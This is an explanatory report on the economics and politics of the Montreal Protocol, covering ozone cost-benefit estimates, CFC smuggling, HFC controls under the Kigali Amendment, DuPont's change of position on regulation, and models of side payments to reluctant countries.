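| Benefit to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
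| Cost to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if no other country had followed, so acting was in its own interest. The estimates depend on projections of skin cancer deaths up to 2165 and on a method that gives considerable weight to the distant future. Sunstein acknowledges that the agency may have had an interest in making the treaty look desirable. But even if the estimated benefit of acting alone were 60 times too high, the actual benefit would still cover the cost.

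In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch likewise concluded that the cuts other countries made in the late 1980s were "entirely consistent with non-cooperative behavior". If each country cuts emissions only as far as suits itself, countries that are richer or care more about the ozone layer should cut more. National income and two indicators of preferences did explain most of the differences between countries' cuts.

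Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that much of the emission data behind this finding consisted of estimates used to fill gaps in the record. These estimates showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the United Nations. Another concern was that the method of filling gaps had itself created the link between income and cuts. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers had relied on the same data at the time. This is a reasonable defence for explaining what governments thought they were doing, but it doesn't show that the cuts took place. Governments that expected a treaty also had reason to start early, so early cuts alone cannot show what they would have done without one.

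The projections for 2100 are stronger evidence against the objection. The United States acting alone would have reduced the projected loss of ozone only from 50 percent to 49. American restraint mattered so much because it would have delayed the damage by several decades, but other countries' growing use of the chemicals would eventually have cancelled out the benefit. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that rich countries at high latitudes were already phasing out the chemicals and needed the treaty to stop countries at lower latitudes from starting to produce them.

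Developing countries had different payoffs. They used few CFCs in 1987, but their demand for refrigeration was growing. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for more than 90 percent of CFCs. Sunstein adds that the extra skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, which gave many developing countries less to gain from restraint. In this report's terms, they were laggards. Industrialised countries eventually agreed to pay their incremental costs, which are the extra costs of complying.

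Some rich countries did not regard the problem as easy. Britain, France and Italy urged caution, and the European Community proposed only a freeze when the United States wanted a 95 percent cut. In 1980 the EPA had proposed a freeze on CFCs in products other than sprays, but American industry blocked it, although the United States' own figures would later justify such a step. Sunstein's objection is convincing for the United States in 1987, but a treaty was still needed to bring in countries for which restraint was not yet in their interest.

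### Where the old chemical stayed cheaper

Some users still wanted CFCs after substitutes became available. When industrialised countries banned production for most domestic uses, smugglers brought the chemicals in from countries where production was still legal, or from countries such as Russia where it had continued past the deadline. DeSombre reports industry estimates that up to 20 percent of the CFCs then in use may have come from the black market. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in value among smuggled goods.

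Car air conditioning created most of the demand for smuggled CFCs. A driver with an old system could either pay hundreds of dollars to convert it or have a garage refill it with CFCs. A garage that bought smuggled refrigerant could undercut its competitors and still make up to $2,000 on a canister. The American tax on CFCs, which had encouraged companies to adopt substitutes, also made smuggling more profitable. Customs officers had trouble catching smugglers because new CFCs are hard to tell from recycled ones, which were legal. Some importers declared that a shipment was only passing through to another country and then sold it locally.

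The black market in CFCs largely served old machines that would eventually wear out, and DeSombre expected it to shrink as old cars were scrapped. Large industrial users avoided smuggled CFCs because these often contained impurities that could damage expensive equipment.

A later case involved new production. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11, a chemical once common in foam, had risen by about 13,000 tons, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, while countries were reporting almost no production. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced about 7,000 tons of that increase to eastern China, using air measurements from South Korea and Japan. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. After the Chinese authorities acted against illegal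 producers, annual global emissions fell by about 18,000 tons between 2018 and 2019.

The ten-country example treats each country as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out companies' incentives to break the rules. A government may prefer to comply because the whole population benefits from the ozone layer, but a foam maker gets almost none of that benefit and keeps all the money it saves by using a banned chemical. As long as the banned product is cheaper to make or use, governments have to keep inspecting companies, even when every state wants the agreement to succeed.

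### A substitute with a harm of its own

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), such as HFC-134a, contain no chlorine and do almost no damage to the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. By 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, as they replaced CFCs and HCFCs and more people bought air conditioners. Without controls, annual HFC emissions were on course to rise from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

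The switch away from CFCs still helped the climate, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases too. Andersen and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2010 the treaty was preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year. This was five to six times the reduction that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, aimed for in its first period. HFCs threatened to undo part of that gain.

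In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to bring HFCs under the treaty. HFCs were the first chemicals on the treaty's list that do not deplete ozone. Under the Kigali Amendment, industrialised countries began cutting in 2019 and must reach an 85 percent reduction by 2036. Most developing countries started in 2024 and have until 2045 to cut by 80 percent. A smaller group starts in 2028 and must reach 85 percent by 2047.

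World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's October 2026 briefing, *Kigali Amendment*. In developing countries the decline began in 2023. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and 175 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified the amendment. The Secretariat expects the full schedule to prevent emissions of more than 80 billion tons of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050 and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

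One year of global decline is a short record. Lower production also does not immediately reduce emissions, because refrigerators and air conditioners already in use can leak for many years, so countries also have to recover and destroy the gas inside them. Some uses, including certain fire-suppression systems in aircraft, still lack a fully workable alternative.

The next generation of replacements may also cause problems. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues point out in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* that many HFCs break down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid, which some definitions count as a long-lasting "forever chemical". Companies are now replacing some HFCs with hydrofluoroolefins, which warm the climate much less but can form the same acid. Refrigerants without fluorine, such as hydrocarbons, do not form the acid, but hydrocarbons are flammable,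 as were some of the refrigerants that CFCs first replaced.

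## When companies come to favour a restriction

DuPont fought controls on CFCs for twelve years. In September 1986 it announced its support for an international limit, and five years later it was urging the American government to end CFC use sooner. New evidence about the ozone layer partly explains the change, but DuPont had also found a way to profit from the restriction.

### How a restriction creates its own supporters

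Suppose a company earns 10 a year from a cheap chemical. It knows how to make a substitute, but the substitute costs several times as much, and users won't pay that while the old chemical is legal. New plants would cost the company 25 a year. The substitute would bring in 30 a year if the company's own country alone banned the old chemical, and 50 if every country did.

| Rules | Income | Cost of new plants | Profit |
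|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ban at home only | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Ban everywhere | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The company does best under an international ban and worst under a purely national one. If its government has no plans to act, supporting controls is risky, because the company could end up with a national ban and no treaty. The risk is worth taking only if the chance of a treaty is better than one in four. Once a national ban looks certain, the company has nothing to lose by pressing for a treaty.

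Building the plants gives the company a much larger stake in an international ban. Before it builds them, a ban is worth 15 a year more to it than no ban. Afterwards, it has to pay 25 a year whether or not anyone buys the substitute. It would then lose 15 a year without a ban, so the ban is worth 40 a year.

The company's lobbying can then change its government's position. Suppose restraint brings a country a benefit of 1 at a cost of 1.2, as with solvents in the earlier example. The government will not act alone. But it will do so if it gives a weight of 0.3 to the profits of the substitute's maker, even though the country gains no more from a healthy ozone layer than before.

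*The Green Spiral* (Kelsey, 2014) describes how this process can repeat. Governments agree on a modest limit, companies invest in response and change their lobbying, and governments can then agree on a stricter limit, which leads to more investment.

Whether companies organise for or against a rule depends on who gains and who loses from it. *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (Oye and Maxwell, 1994) describes two situations. In a "Stiglerian" situation, named after the economist George Stigler, the regulated companies gain from the rule and many others share the cost. Such rules tend to last. In an "Olsonian" situation, named after the economist Mancur Olson, a few companies bear the cost and many others share the benefits. The rule is unstable because the companies organise better than the beneficiaries.

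However, company support doesn't prove that a rule is worthwhile. If a ban brings five producers $20 million each and costs 100 million customers $2 each, the producers gain $100 million and the customers lose $200 million. Each producer still has good reason to hire lobbyists, while no customer would do so over $2. Such a ban is worth having only if its environmental benefit is worth at least $100 million.

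### DuPont's change of position

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. After Molina and Rowland's warning, the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health, but it asked Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence. A spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

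After losing the fight over aerosol sprays, American producers had too many plants and could not raise their prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report an estimate that the unilateral American ban cost DuPont and other American producers 20 percent of the world market.

In 1980 DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of producers and users, to resist further American controls. Scientists then lowered their estimates of ozone loss, the new Reagan administration showed little interest in regulation, and DuPont stopped its research on substitutes. According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005), the company had already spent about $70 million on them.

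The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the threat of regulation. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began a review which concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. Management accepted their advice that production should not rise, and DuPont restarted its research. After the Alliance announced its own change of position in September, DuPont publicly supported an international limit.

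DuPont did not yet favour a ban. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol also depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

*Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company, reports that on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to American senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March an international panel of scientists, with McFarland as its only member from industry, reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

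The timetable was still in dispute. In January 1990 DuPont testified that bringing the end of CFCs forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a website that collects industry warnings about regulation. That September the company completed its first large plant for the substitute HFC-134a. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. By 1992 DuPont was openly disappointed with demand for HFC-134a, and one official said a faster end to CFCs would help.

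### Why DuPont changed

Maxwell and Briscoe stress profit from substitutes above other explanations. The two most common CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and any large chemical company could make them. The substitutes required sophisticated engineering and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so DuPont expected fewer competitors and higher margins. But these conditions were broadly the same in the early 1980s, when no rule yet required customers to switch.

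American companies also feared strict rules at home that their competitors would not have to obey. DeSombre considers this a major reason why they asked for a treaty, and they had already lost business this way over sprays. In the example, whether competitors face the same rules makes the difference between a profit of 5 and a profit of 25. DuPont's insistence on equal treatment with the Europeans fits this explanation well.

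DuPont attributed its 1988 decision to the science, and one of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week it was made. The panel's report probably did determine the timing, given the sequence of events that March. But other producers and most users had access to the same report, and many continued to defend the treaty's 50 percent cut. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already settled on substitutes in 1986 and that the new findings only hastened its exit.

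The evidence for two other motives, fear of lawsuits and expiring patents, is weak. DuPont might have feared lawsuits, especially after publicly promising to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. But Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, do not list liability among the causes. Some sceptics of ozone science claimed that producers had invented the problem because their patents were expiring. But General Motors patented CFCs around 1930, so the original patents had run out decades earlier, and DuPont's officials denied that patents played any part.

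The stronger explanations depend on one another. New evidence made regulation at home more likely, which made the old business less secure, and a treaty then offered a better return than continuing to fight regulation. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school case study, examines why DuPont did not act in the early 1970s. One answer is that it faced no serious threat of a ban, so it had more to lose than to gain by asking for one.

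It also mattered that CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987. A company that made only CFCs would have found it much harder to risk an early exit.

DuPont may not have determined American policy, because the government's own estimates of costs and benefits, which Sunstein stresses, already gave officials reason to want a treaty. But the company's change of position removed those officials' strongest domestic opponent and made it hard for other producers to say that substitutes were impossible.

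### The European producers

European companies suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted a treaty to exploit it. They reluctantly accepted a limit on CFC production, but only one that left room for growth. The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

After 1987 the producers pursued different strategies. In June 1990 the parties met in London to tighten the treaty. Kelsey compared what each producer had invested by then with the position its government took at the meeting.

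| Company | Investment in substitutes | Government's position on CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont (United States) | Heavy, in both HFCs and HCFCs | End use by 2000, with slower cuts on the way |
| ICI (Britain) | Heavy, almost all in HFC-134a | Had moved from resisting stricter controls to supporting them |
| Atochem (France) | Modest, mostly in HCFCs | Still resisted |
| Hoechst (Germany) | Little | Wanted a rapid end |

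Britain and France offer the most informative comparison. Both governments resisted controls before 1987 and received the same scientific reports afterwards. In Britain, ICI asked for stricter international rules in November 1988 and started building an HFC-134a plant, and the government softened its position. In France, Atochem and the government both held back.

Hoechst does not fit the pattern, because the German government changed its position before the company did. Germany had a strong environmental movement, and its government turned against CFCs in 1986, while Hoechst was still lobbying for weak controls in 1987. Hoechst accepted an eventual end to production in December 1988 and stopped in 1994, before any other producer. CFCs made up only 0.5 percent of its sales, and Falkner adds that it was already moving out of cheap bulk chemicals.

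Four countries are too few to settle whether companies' investments influenced governments' positions or the reverse. ICI may have invested because it expected the British government to give way, and environmental campaigns were growing in several countries at once. The next stage of the negotiations gives Kelsey's account some support, because governments disagreed over which substitutes to restrict and largely favoured the products their own companies had invested in.

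### Why users matter as much as makers

A producer can't earn anything from a substitute that nobody buys. Users can also find their own solution or ask for more time.

Chemical companies first offered HCFC-22 to European aerosol makers. Then some aerosol makers began advertising products that did no harm to ozone at all, and the rest no longer wanted to be seen using an HCFC. Within about two years of the treaty, the industry had moved to hydrocarbons, and the chemical companies had lost the market. Falkner argues that this helped European governments consider stricter controls in 1990.

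Electronics companies had called the solvent CFC-113 essential, and the American armed forces, their largest customer, required it. But cleaning was a small part of the cost of a circuit board, and the companies did not depend on chemical suppliers for new ideas. World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tons in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The companies' success in replacing CFC-113 also weakened the makers of another solvent, methyl chloroform, who lobbied unsuccessfully in 1990 to keep it out of the treaty.

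Refrigerator and air-conditioner makers worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a replacement for ozone-depleting chemicals. The sector's use of these chemicals rose from about 420,000 tons in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Greenpeace broke this pattern in Germany in 1992 by persuading a nearly bankrupt manufacturer, DKK Scharfenstein, to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. By 1996 hydrocarbon refrigerators had 90 percent of the German household market, a serious setback for the chemical company Hoechst's plans to sell HFCs.

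Users can slow a phase-out even after manufacturers have accepted it. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but 140 million American cars had air conditioners that ran on them. Carmakers feared a shortage, and the government, worried about angry drivers, asked DuPont to keep producing them for another year.

The costs were spread so widely that most users had too little at stake to resist. Maxwell and Briscoe counted this among the reasons for the treaty's success, and they doubted that climate policy would have the same advantage.

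### When company support fails or turns against stricter rules

Some companies lose from a restriction and have no share in the replacement. In 1992 governments considered adding methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, to the treaty. Its main users were farmers, who had not been through the earlier rounds of limits and investment. The United States wanted controls, partly because its own law already covered the chemical, but American farmers lobbied against them. France, Israel and many developing countries also objected. The parties agreed only to freeze use at its 1991 level from 1995, even though the evidence that had led them to ban CFCs applied to methyl bromide too. Kelsey takes this as a sign that scientific agreement alone is not enough.

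Support is also weak when the gains are spread too thinly for anyone to organise in support. If a ban costs three companies $50 million each and brings 10,000 small suppliers $20,000 each, the suppliers gain more in total, but few will pay for a lobbyist. Oye and Maxwell suggest compensating the losers in such cases, so that they have less reason to oppose the ban.

The third problem is that once a restriction has succeeded, the companies that profit from it may resist controls on the substitutes they sell. This happened with HCFCs, which replaced CFCs but still do some damage to ozone. The 1987 treaty did not cover HCFCs, and companies quickly expanded production of one of them, HCFC-22, although scientists warned in 1988 that it might soon be unacceptable. DuPont planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs.

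When American environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, a DuPont spokesman told Congress in 1990 to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. The company argued that even the possibility of a ban would discourage investment and keep users on CFCs for longer. Congress limited HCFCs anyway, but the producers did better internationally:

- In London in 1990 the parties agreed only on a voluntary end to HCFC use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible.
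- In Copenhagen in 1992 they set binding limits, but the United States, with French support, won permission to use HCFCs in the air conditioners of large buildings until 2030.
- In Vienna in 1995 expert advisers judged an end by 2015 technically feasible but too expensive. The parties chose 2020 and allowed another ten years for servicing old equipment.

ICI had invested almost entirely in HFCs, so it stood to gain from an early phase-out of HCFCs. Britain and most of the European Community pressed for faster cuts, while the United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, now asked for more time. In 2007 the parties sped up the phase-out, partly because HCFCs also warm the climate.

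HFC makers had a similar advantage over hydrocarbons. American refrigerator manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a, and they blocked the German hydrocarbon design with the help of safety rules that kept such models off the market. Although HFCs warm the climate, the treaty did not cover them until the 2016 amendment.

The producers' argument about investment had some basis. If a plant costs $100 million and earns $10 million a year, its owner needs ten years to recover the money. A ban after five years would leave the owner $50 million short, and a company that expected such a ban would not build the plant. But permission to sell for thirty years gives the owner far more time than it needs. Governments can avoid some of this conflict by setting an end date for a temporary substitute before companies build the plants.

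### Signs that a coalition has shifted

Kelsey lists evidence that would show whether companies' interests have changed. Together with the ozone case, it suggests several things to look for in any industry:

- Companies are building full-scale plants for the substitute. Research is a weaker sign, because they can shelve it cheaply, as DuPont did in the early 1980s.
- They are closing plants that make the old product, or have promised to do so by a date that outsiders can check.
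- A leading company has broken with its trade association, or the association has changed its own position.
- Lobbyists who used to oppose any rule now ask for the same rule for all competitors, or complain that demand for the substitute is growing too slowly.
- Large customers have committed themselves to the substitute and removed the old product from their specifications.
- Governments whose companies have invested are asking for stricter limits, while governments whose companies have not invested still resist.
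- Companies that support limits on the old product also accept an end date for their own replacement. If they refuse one, they are likely to oppose the next round of controls.

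## When paying reluctant countries works

If all ten countries in the earlier example showed restraint, together they would gain far more than they would give up, so the countries that want restraint could pay the others to go along. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, compares such unused gains to free lunches, which countries should be able to share through negotiation and side payments. But Barrett (2001), in *International cooperation for sale*, argues that payments between similar countries change almost nothing, because each would rather receive money than pay it.

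### Why payments do little between similar countries

In the original example, where restraint costs a country 4 and is worth 1 to each of the ten, an agreement among five fails because a member that left would get 4 instead of 1. The others would have to pay it 3 to stay, but each of them has the same reason to leave. The five have a total of 5 to share, and would need 20 to give every member the 4 it could get by leaving. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) concludes that identical countries cannot buy cooperation from one another, because if one has a reason to free ride, they all do.

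Members could instead pay outsiders to hold back. Four countries that sign just break even. An outsider that held back would lose a net 3, but the four members would gain 4 between them. Paying all six outsiders 3 each costs 18, or 4.5 per member, and all ten countries then hold back. Each member ends up with 10 − 4 − 4.5 = 1.5, and each paid country with 10 − 4 + 3 = 9. Everyone is better off than before, but every government would rather be one of the six, so each has a reason to wait for an offer instead of signing.

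Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that payments could bring in more countries, and sometimes all of them, if there was some form of commitment. In the example, four of the ten countries would have to promise to remain members whatever the others did. Since all ten are alike, it is hard to see why any particular four would make that promise.

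### Donors and laggards

Now suppose that four of the ten countries gain 2 from each country's restraint and the other six, the laggards, gain only 0.2. Each laggard would lose from universal restraint unless the others paid it, so its refusal is believable even if it would end the whole agreement. In the original example, a country whose refusal ended a full agreement would lose 6, so the others could suspect a bluff.

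In Barrett's analysis, strong asymmetry between countries in effect commits some of them to staying outside an agreement that offers no payments. The asymmetry also determines which countries pay. Princeton SPIA's *When Do Side Payments Between Countries Generate Positive Results*, a summary of work by the political scientist Ethan Kapstein, describes a common form of it, in which voters in a rich country care about the climate and those in a poorer one care more about growth and poverty.

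The table shows what the four donors would have to pay, assuming they practice restraint themselves. They would have to pay each laggard the cost of restraint minus the 0.2 it gains from its own restraint.

| | Restraint costs 4 | Restraint costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment each laggard needs | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Total bill for six laggards | 22.8 | 7.8 |
| Bill per donor | 5.7 | 1.95 |
| Gain per donor from the six laggards' restraint | 12 | 12 |
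| Result for a donor that pays for one laggard alone | −1.8 | 0.7 |

When restraint costs 4, the donors benefit if they share the payments, but none of them would pay even one laggard on its own. If a substitute cuts the cost to 1.5, a single donor gains by paying. The donors also hold back without an agreement at that cost, because each gains 2 from its own restraint. A donor paying on its own breaks even at a cost of 2.2, where the price of a laggard's restraint equals the 2 that it is worth to that donor.

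Payments also mean that donors don't have to do the research needed to lower the cost to 0.2. They can also make the substitute cheaper if its cost falls as more countries adopt it.

### How much cooperation money can buy

At a cost of 4, each donor also has a reason to leave its agreement with the other donors. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge show that payments can keep members in an agreement only if the members' total gain is larger than the sum of what each would get by being the only one to leave.

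In the example, an agreement between two donors and the six laggards passes this test. The eight countries gain 9.6 in total by holding back. A laggard that left would get 1.4, because the other seven would continue. A donor that left would get nothing, because the remaining members would no longer gain enough to continue. To keep everyone in, the laggards must therefore receive at least 6 × 1.4 = 8.4 of the total gain. After the donors pay them enough to reach that amount, 1.2 remains, or 0.6 for each donor.

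The other two donors get 16 each without paying or holding back. If one of them joined, any of the three donors could leave without ending the agreement, and each would want to. Even so, the agreement brings the ten countries a total of 41.6, out of a possible 52. Without payments, only two donors would hold back and the total would be 10.4.

Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge find the same pattern in a model where countries choose how much to emit. Only one or two countries that suffer high environmental damage pay others to join, and they can attract more countries when the difference in damage is larger. Differences in the cost of cutting emissions hardly increase participation. As more low-cost countries join, each would gain more by leaving, and the high-cost countries' ability to pay them does not grow fast enough to offset this.

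Payments work better in other models. McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, simulated twenty countries that could trade pollution permits, so a country with high costs could pay one with low costs to make cuts instead. When benefits and costs were of similar size, stable agreements achieved 47 percent of the possible emission cuts beyond what countries would make alone, and 72 percent of the possible gain in payoffs. With identical countries, the figures were 5 percent and 9 percent.

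*The Anti-Paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) models agreements where benefits and costs can differ in any way across countries. With well-designed payments, an agreement among all countries could be stable and bring large gains, especially if benefits and costs are very uneven. The paper's payment rule gives each member what it would get by leaving, plus a share of whatever remains. The rule wastes no money, but it pays a country according to how well it could do as a free rider, which other members may find hard to accept.

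Whether payments work also depends on the kind of problem. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* considers cases where the country that does least determines the level of protection for everyone. It also finds that differences between countries can help make an agreement stable if countries make payments, but cooperation tends to gain little in those cases.

Some experimental evidence supports payments. In a 2025 laboratory experiment described by the Frankfurt School, groups succeeded more often when transfers were possible, and each dollar bought larger emission cuts. Dong surveys the theory in *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries* and concludes that payments do little among similar countries and often help among dissimilar ones, but finds no general rule.

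### When the offer of money keeps countries out

Countries sometimes join an environmental agreement for reasons unrelated to the environment, such as feeling bound by a norm or fearing a loss of trade. *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement* (Hoel and Schneider, 1997) models these pressures as a penalty for staying out that grows with the number of members. It compares agreements whose members pay outsiders to cut emissions with agreements that rule out such payments.

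| Countries in total | Members without payments | Members with payments |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 | 14 | 3 |
| 100 | 54 | 3 |

Payments in the model cover only what outsiders lose by cutting emissions, so outsiders make no profit. But members have to fund the payments, and a country can avoid its share of the bill by not joining. With a hundred countries, emissions can end up higher than they would without payments. In one case, emissions would be 100 if countries ignored the damage and 40 under full cooperation. They are about 82 when the agreement rules out payments and about 98 when members pay outsiders.

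Hoel and Schneider assume that offering money leaves the norm against staying out as strong as before. If payments made staying out more respectable, membership would fall further. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge think the result depends critically on how the model specifies what a country loses by staying out.

*Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a club has at most two or three members without payments. When members can pay non-members, the club grows to at least half of all countries, and every country is better off. The results differ partly because in Hoel and Schneider's model a norm already keeps 54 of 100 countries in the agreement before any payments, so payments can undermine a large agreement, while Dutta and Mateen start with almost no cooperation.

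Donors can reduce this danger by paying only countries that would not join without payment. A government can easily claim to be reluctant, so eligibility should depend on something it cannot change to suit the negotiations, such as national income.

### Donors that leave the bill to others

In the example with a cost of 4, two donors paid for all six laggards and the other two paid nothing. A cheaper substitute reduces the total payment but does not determine who makes it. At a cost of 1.5, one donor could pay the whole 7.8 and still have a net gain of 4.2, but each would prefer that another donor paid.

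Assessed shares help with this. Governments agree in advance what fraction of any bill each will pay, as they do for the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund. When restraint costs 4, a donor deciding alone would have to pay 3.8 for one more laggard and would gain only 2. If the four donors each pay a quarter, each pays 0.95 for the same benefit, so all four want the fund to pay for every laggard.

A donor would still be tempted to withhold its share, because the other three would probably continue without it. They would owe 7.6 each and still gain 12. But assessed shares make it clear which government has failed to pay. A joint target doesn't, because it doesn't specify how much each government owes. For example, in 2009 governments set a joint goal of raising $100 billion a year for climate action in developing countries, and in 2024 they agreed to triple it to $300 billion a year by 2035.

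### Recipients that raise the price

A reluctant country knows its own costs better than the donors do, so it may be able to get a larger payment by overstating them. If its true cost is 1.5, it would accept a payment of 1.3, but its restraint is worth 8 to the four donors together. If the two sides split the difference between 1.3 and 8, the donors pay 4.65. If the country convinces them that it needs at least 3, they pay 5.5.

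Harstad points out that the prospect of receiving transfers can lead countries to bargain harder, or to send negotiators who are themselves reluctant to cooperate. A government might appoint a minister who really does regard 3 as the minimum and so would not have to bluff. This is risky for the laggard too, because a donor negotiating alone would walk away rather than pay more than 2.

An incremental-cost rule limits the payment to the extra cost of complying, which outside experts can check. Suppose a factory needs a new machine that costs $10 million, and a version that works with the substitute costs $12 million. The incremental cost is $2 million, but the owner may ask for the full $12 million by saying that the old machine would have lasted for years. Experts can look up machine prices, but to judge that claim they have to estimate what the owner would have done without the agreement.

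Some recipients may create a harm to collect money for stopping it. If a country can build a polluting factory for 1 and donors will pay 1.3 to close it, the country earns 0.3 by building the factory and then closing it. Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production, raised this concern. Donors can refuse to pay for anything built after a fixed date, preferably one before the negotiations began. But then a poor country that would have built the factory anyway gets no help.

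### Which side has to trust the other

The timing of payments matters because the donor and the reluctant country rarely act at the same moment. If the donor pays first, the reluctant country can keep the money and continue as before, and if the reluctant country acts first, the donor can refuse to pay.

Suppose restraint costs a laggard 1.5 each year. It must first spend 1 on equipment, and the other 0.5 comes later, when the laggard also gains 0.2 from its own restraint. One donor gains 2 a year from this laggard's restraint, and the deal ends for good if either side breaks it. The table shows the lowest total yearly payment that would work. Impatient governments value next year's payoff half as much as this year's, and patient ones value it 80 percent as much.

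| When the donor pays | Impatient governments | Patient governments |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | None works | 1.63 |
| After the laggard buys the equipment | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| After the donor verifies restraint | None works | 1.30 |
| 1 after the equipment, 0.3 after restraint | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Into an account that a third party releases after restraint | 1.30 | 1.30 |

Payment in advance must include a bonus large enough to make the laggard want the deal to continue. For an impatient laggard, the total payment would be 2.6, which is more than its restraint is worth to the donor. Payment on results needs no bonus, but an impatient donor would rather save 1.3 now by not paying than keep a deal that earns it 0.7 a year. The laggard can foresee this, so it never buys the equipment.

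Paying after the laggard has bought the equipment avoids both difficulties. At that point the laggard loses only another 0.3 by finishing, and the donor still has a reason to pay because it has not yet received the benefit. Splitting the payment into two instalments works at the lowest price, because neither side ever has much to gain by breaking the agreement.

Kerr, Lippert and Lou (2019), in *Financial Transfers and Climate Cooperation*, compared single payments at each of these stages in a more general model. Payment after investment supported cooperation in the widest range of cases, while payment on results was cheapest wherever it worked. Donors got both advantages if they could commit their money to a trusted third party that then paid on results. The published version, *Transfers in climate action teams* (2025), reaches the same conclusions. Brazil's Amazon Fund, which collects donations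 to reduce deforestation, combines elements of payment in advance, after investment and on results.

Payment on results looks even better in Dutta and Radner (2025), *Climate payments*, where it always leads to an efficient outcome. However, it depends on someone measuring the results. Kerr and colleagues also considered countries that can see only an imprecise figure for total emissions. These countries may punish one another when nobody has cheated, or miss real cheating, so fewer agreements hold. The ranking of the payment schemes stays the same, and well-chosen payments make mistaken punishments rarer and shorter.

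### Cash, technology and concessions

Cash is the simplest form of payment because a recipient can use it for whatever it lacks, and donors can divide it into shares and instalments. It can also settle disputes outside environmental policy. The United States paid Brazil $147 million a year in a dispute over American cotton subsidies, as Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay report in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*. They argue that cooperation between states is generally inefficient without side payments. But cash is easy to divert to other purposes, and a donor's next government may cancel it.

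Technology transfer gives the recipient equipment, designs or training instead of money. If a donor's engineers can cut a laggard's cost from 4 to 1.5, their help is worth 2.5 to the laggard and reduces the cash it needs from 3.8 to 1.3. Once the design exists, sharing it with another country may cost the donor little. But a private company often owns the design, and the donor may have to buy a licence. The donor also cannot take back knowledge if the recipient breaks its promise, so spare parts and further training, which the donor can withhold, are better suited to instalments.

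Technology that cuts the laggard's cost to 0.2 or less has another advantage, because the laggard then keeps holding back in its own interest and the donors can stop paying. If the cost stays at 1.5, the donors have to pay 1.3 every year for as long as they want the restraint to last.

A donor can also offer a concession on another issue, such as lower tariffs or military support. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage* traces the idea of negotiating two issues together to work by Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett in 1979 and James Sebenius in 1983. Suppose a tariff cut is worth 1.5 to a laggard and costs the donors 0.4. The donors then compensate the laggard for less than a third of what an equally valuable cash payment would cost them. They can also restore the tariff if the laggard breaks its promise, and Kennard and colleagues find that links across issues and over time make promises more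 credible. But linked negotiations involve more ministries and interest groups, and a dispute over one issue can delay agreement on the other.

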